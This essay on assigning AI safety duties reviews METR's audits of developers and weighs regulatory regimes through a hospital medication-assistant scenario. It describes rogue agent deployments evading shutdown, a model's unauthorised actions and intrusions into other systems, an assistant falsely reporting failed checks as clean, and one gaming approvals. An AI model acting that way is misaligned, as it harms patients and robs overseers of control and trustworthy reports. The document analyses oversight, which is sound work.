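METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of oversight of internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR designed the exercise around companies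 rather than single models, and intended to repeat it periodically whether or not anyone had released a new model.

Companies participated voluntarily and could withdraw at any point without METR disclosing it. Developers' own commitments may not make up for this. In a list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

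### An outside check on one developer's evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much an outside check can depend on evidence that only one company has. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. It based this on a chain of claims, listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

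Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and much less because of its safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

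The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. No customer, network operator or member of the public could have corrected the more favorable impression given by the public evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Public use can provide some of the evidence about a model. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This supports the view that overseers should study systems in use. But a model that stays inside the company, like one of those covered in the August report, produces no such public record.

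Anthropic then gave METR much more access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that, from mid-October, six METR staff could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on this kind of access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

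Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable because a developer also has a duty to protect algorithmic secrets. Confidential review would let outsiders check the reasoning while the developer protects those secrets, but someone has to be able to require it, and METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to give it.

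An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill may also be too gentle. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected how it designed the four-company exercise, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Both problems are reasons to give evaluators legal rights of access and better standards. Moving the duty to users would solve neither, because a user such as a hospital has even less power over a frontier company than METR has.

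### Duties after release

After a model is released, more people can share the safety work. A frontier company that hosts its own model can monitor requests from all customers and withdraw the model from all of them at once. A start-up using the model can monitor only its own product, though it understands that product better. If the weights are open, each host controls only its own copies, so entity-based rules preserve the duty to withdraw a model only when the developer keeps it on its own servers.

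Developers can also fail to monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a monitoring gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report and that customers could not have detected.

Whoever holds the records should be responsible for reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute, while testing Mythos 5, was the first to see that the model had taken unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. But only Anthropic could search its own history for similar cases. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts only when it was gathering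 material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth intrusion. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A duty to report only what users notice would have led to neither search, and the prospect of outside scrutiny improved the company's own searching.

Protection for staff who report problems depends partly on the other duties. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. If no law requires a developer to secure its weights, an engineer who reports poor security may not be reporting a breach. Repealing a safety duty can therefore remove protection from employees who complain that the company neglects it. SB 53 partly avoids this by also protecting some staff when they report serious danger.

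Almost any regime can make someone pay for damage, but it is harder to make the right party pay enough. A start-up may have little money, and the largest harms could cost more than even a frontier company owns, so liability can supplement the other duties but not replace them.

### The wrong dose

The hospital's medication assistant shows how the regimes differ in practice. Suppose its model learned in training to sometimes report that a check found no problem when the tool had failed to respond. The drug-interaction checker times out, and the assistant writes "no interactions found". The patient, who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, receives an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and bleeds badly.

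Three parties had a chance to prevent this. The developer could have found the habit during training. The start-up could have written its software to block every order whenever the checker failed. The hospital could have kept a pharmacist on duty at night to review the orders.

Noticing the fault beforehand is difficult for a single hospital. Say the checker times out on 1 order in 1,000, the model misreports 5% of those failures, and 1 in 50 of the misreported orders involves a dangerous combination. The chance of a dangerous order is then

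1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 1,000,000.

A hospital with 500 orders a day would see one such case about every five and a half years, and would probably blame chance or a tired nurse. If the start-up serves 200 hospitals, it would see one every ten days. The developer might also see the same behavior at other customers, such as banks or law firms. However, medical privacy rules and contracts may stop the developer from reading hospital records, so the start-up would need to send it reports without patients' details.

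| Regime | Who must notice | Who can correct the fault | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based | The hospital and the start-up | Both can block unsafe orders; only the developer can retrain the model, but it has no duty to | The hospital and the start-up |
| Ecosystem-wide | The start-up and the operator of the network | The operator can suspend the assistant everywhere; only the developer can retrain the model | The agent's owner, from a deposit or insurance |
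| Entity-based | The developer, if its duties cover ordinary harm | The developer can retrain the model; the hospital has no new duty to restore the pharmacist | The developer, and others under ordinary law |

Use-based rules work quite well in this case. Changing the start-up's software is the quickest repair, and the pharmacist is the surest protection. Even if only hospitals had to report such accidents, a health regulator could combine their reports and find the pattern. But every other start-up that bought the model would still have the same hidden problem, and the developer could decide that the model wasn't worth retraining.

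Entity-based rules might not help this patient at all. Laws like SB 53 focus on catastrophes, and one patient's bleeding is too small a harm to trigger a report. Supporters of frontier oversight should concede that a developer can meet every duty about pathogens and cyberattacks while its model causes medical accidents. Patients would have to rely mostly on existing medical law for protection against those accidents.

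An advantage of the ecosystem-wide regime is that an operator that receives reports from many hospitals can suspend the assistant in all of them within minutes. This protects patients until someone repairs the fault, as long as each hospital can return to manual orders.

Ordinary liability law can also make each party liable for the patient's whole loss. Suppose a court awards $2 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the start-up and 20% to the developer. If each owes only its own share and the start-up is bankrupt, the patient loses $600,000. Under joint liability, the patient can collect the full amount from the hospital or the developer, and whichever pays must try to recover the other shares. The developer can reasonably object to paying $2 million for a fifth of the fault. Many US states therefore limit joint liability for parties with a small share of the fault.

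Different kinds of liability can also apply together. Queensborough Community College's textbook page *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* describes "mixed responsibility" for software that someone modifies for a client. The product's maker may be liable for a defect even without negligence, while whoever modified it may be liable for careless work. US courts don't always treat software as a product, but a revised EU directive explicitly does, for products sold after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can owe the victim the whole amount. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. In the hospital case, that would give the patient a way to get the developer's training records, which use-based rules alone would not.

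### Duties that model rules leave unassigned

The distributed intelligence framing is most useful for finding safety duties that no developer can perform alone. For example, however thoroughly a developer tests a hospital's model, those tests can't show whether an agent that claims to represent an insurer really does.

Identifying agents is therefore a separate duty. Before the assistant accepts an approval for treatment, it should be able to check who owns the other agent and what the owner has authorised it to do. Browsers already check websites in a similar way, using certificates issued by trusted organisations. An agent's owner would have to register it, and the certificate issuer would have to check the owner. Model tests can't replace these checks, because an honest insurer and a fraudster may use the same model. Compulsory registration would reduce privacy, since a person may want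 an agent to ask about an illness anonymously. The issuer could keep the owner's name secret unless a court ordered its release.

Someone must also be responsible for monitoring interactions. The hospital's assistant might learn that a certain phrase gets requests approved, and start using it whether or not it describes the patient. The requests would look successful in the hospital's records and well documented in the insurer's, so someone would have to compare both with the patients' actual conditions. A health regulator could require both companies to store each exchange under the same reference number, much as Germany requires petrol stations to report their prices. The regulator could then request a sample instead of reading every message.

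Shared infrastructure often has too few people looking after it. In 2014, researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the internet's traffic. Its small team had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies that relied on the program then began helping to pay for its maintenance. Agents also share software packages, skill marketplaces and messaging protocols. Legislators could require the largest commercial users to contribute to maintenance and security checks, and require marketplace operators to remove dangerous software. A widely used model is also shared infrastructure, so its developer should warn customers before changing it.

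Emergency stops across companies are the hardest of these duties to assign. A single developer can slow or stop its own work. OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). But an incident could involve agents that run on several companies' models and rent machines from several cloud providers, and no single company could stop them all. US stock exchanges have solved a simpler version of this problem by all suspending trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon.

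An equivalent for AI would need an official with the authority to order a stop, a rule for when to order one, and companies that had practised cutting off agents' access. A stop ordered on a false alarm could do serious harm if hospitals had no way to order medicines by hand. Some owners might ignore the order, and agents in a rogue deployment might have no owner to receive it. Cloud companies would then need the authority and the technical means to shut down the machines running those agents, but agents on privately owned computers could still continue.
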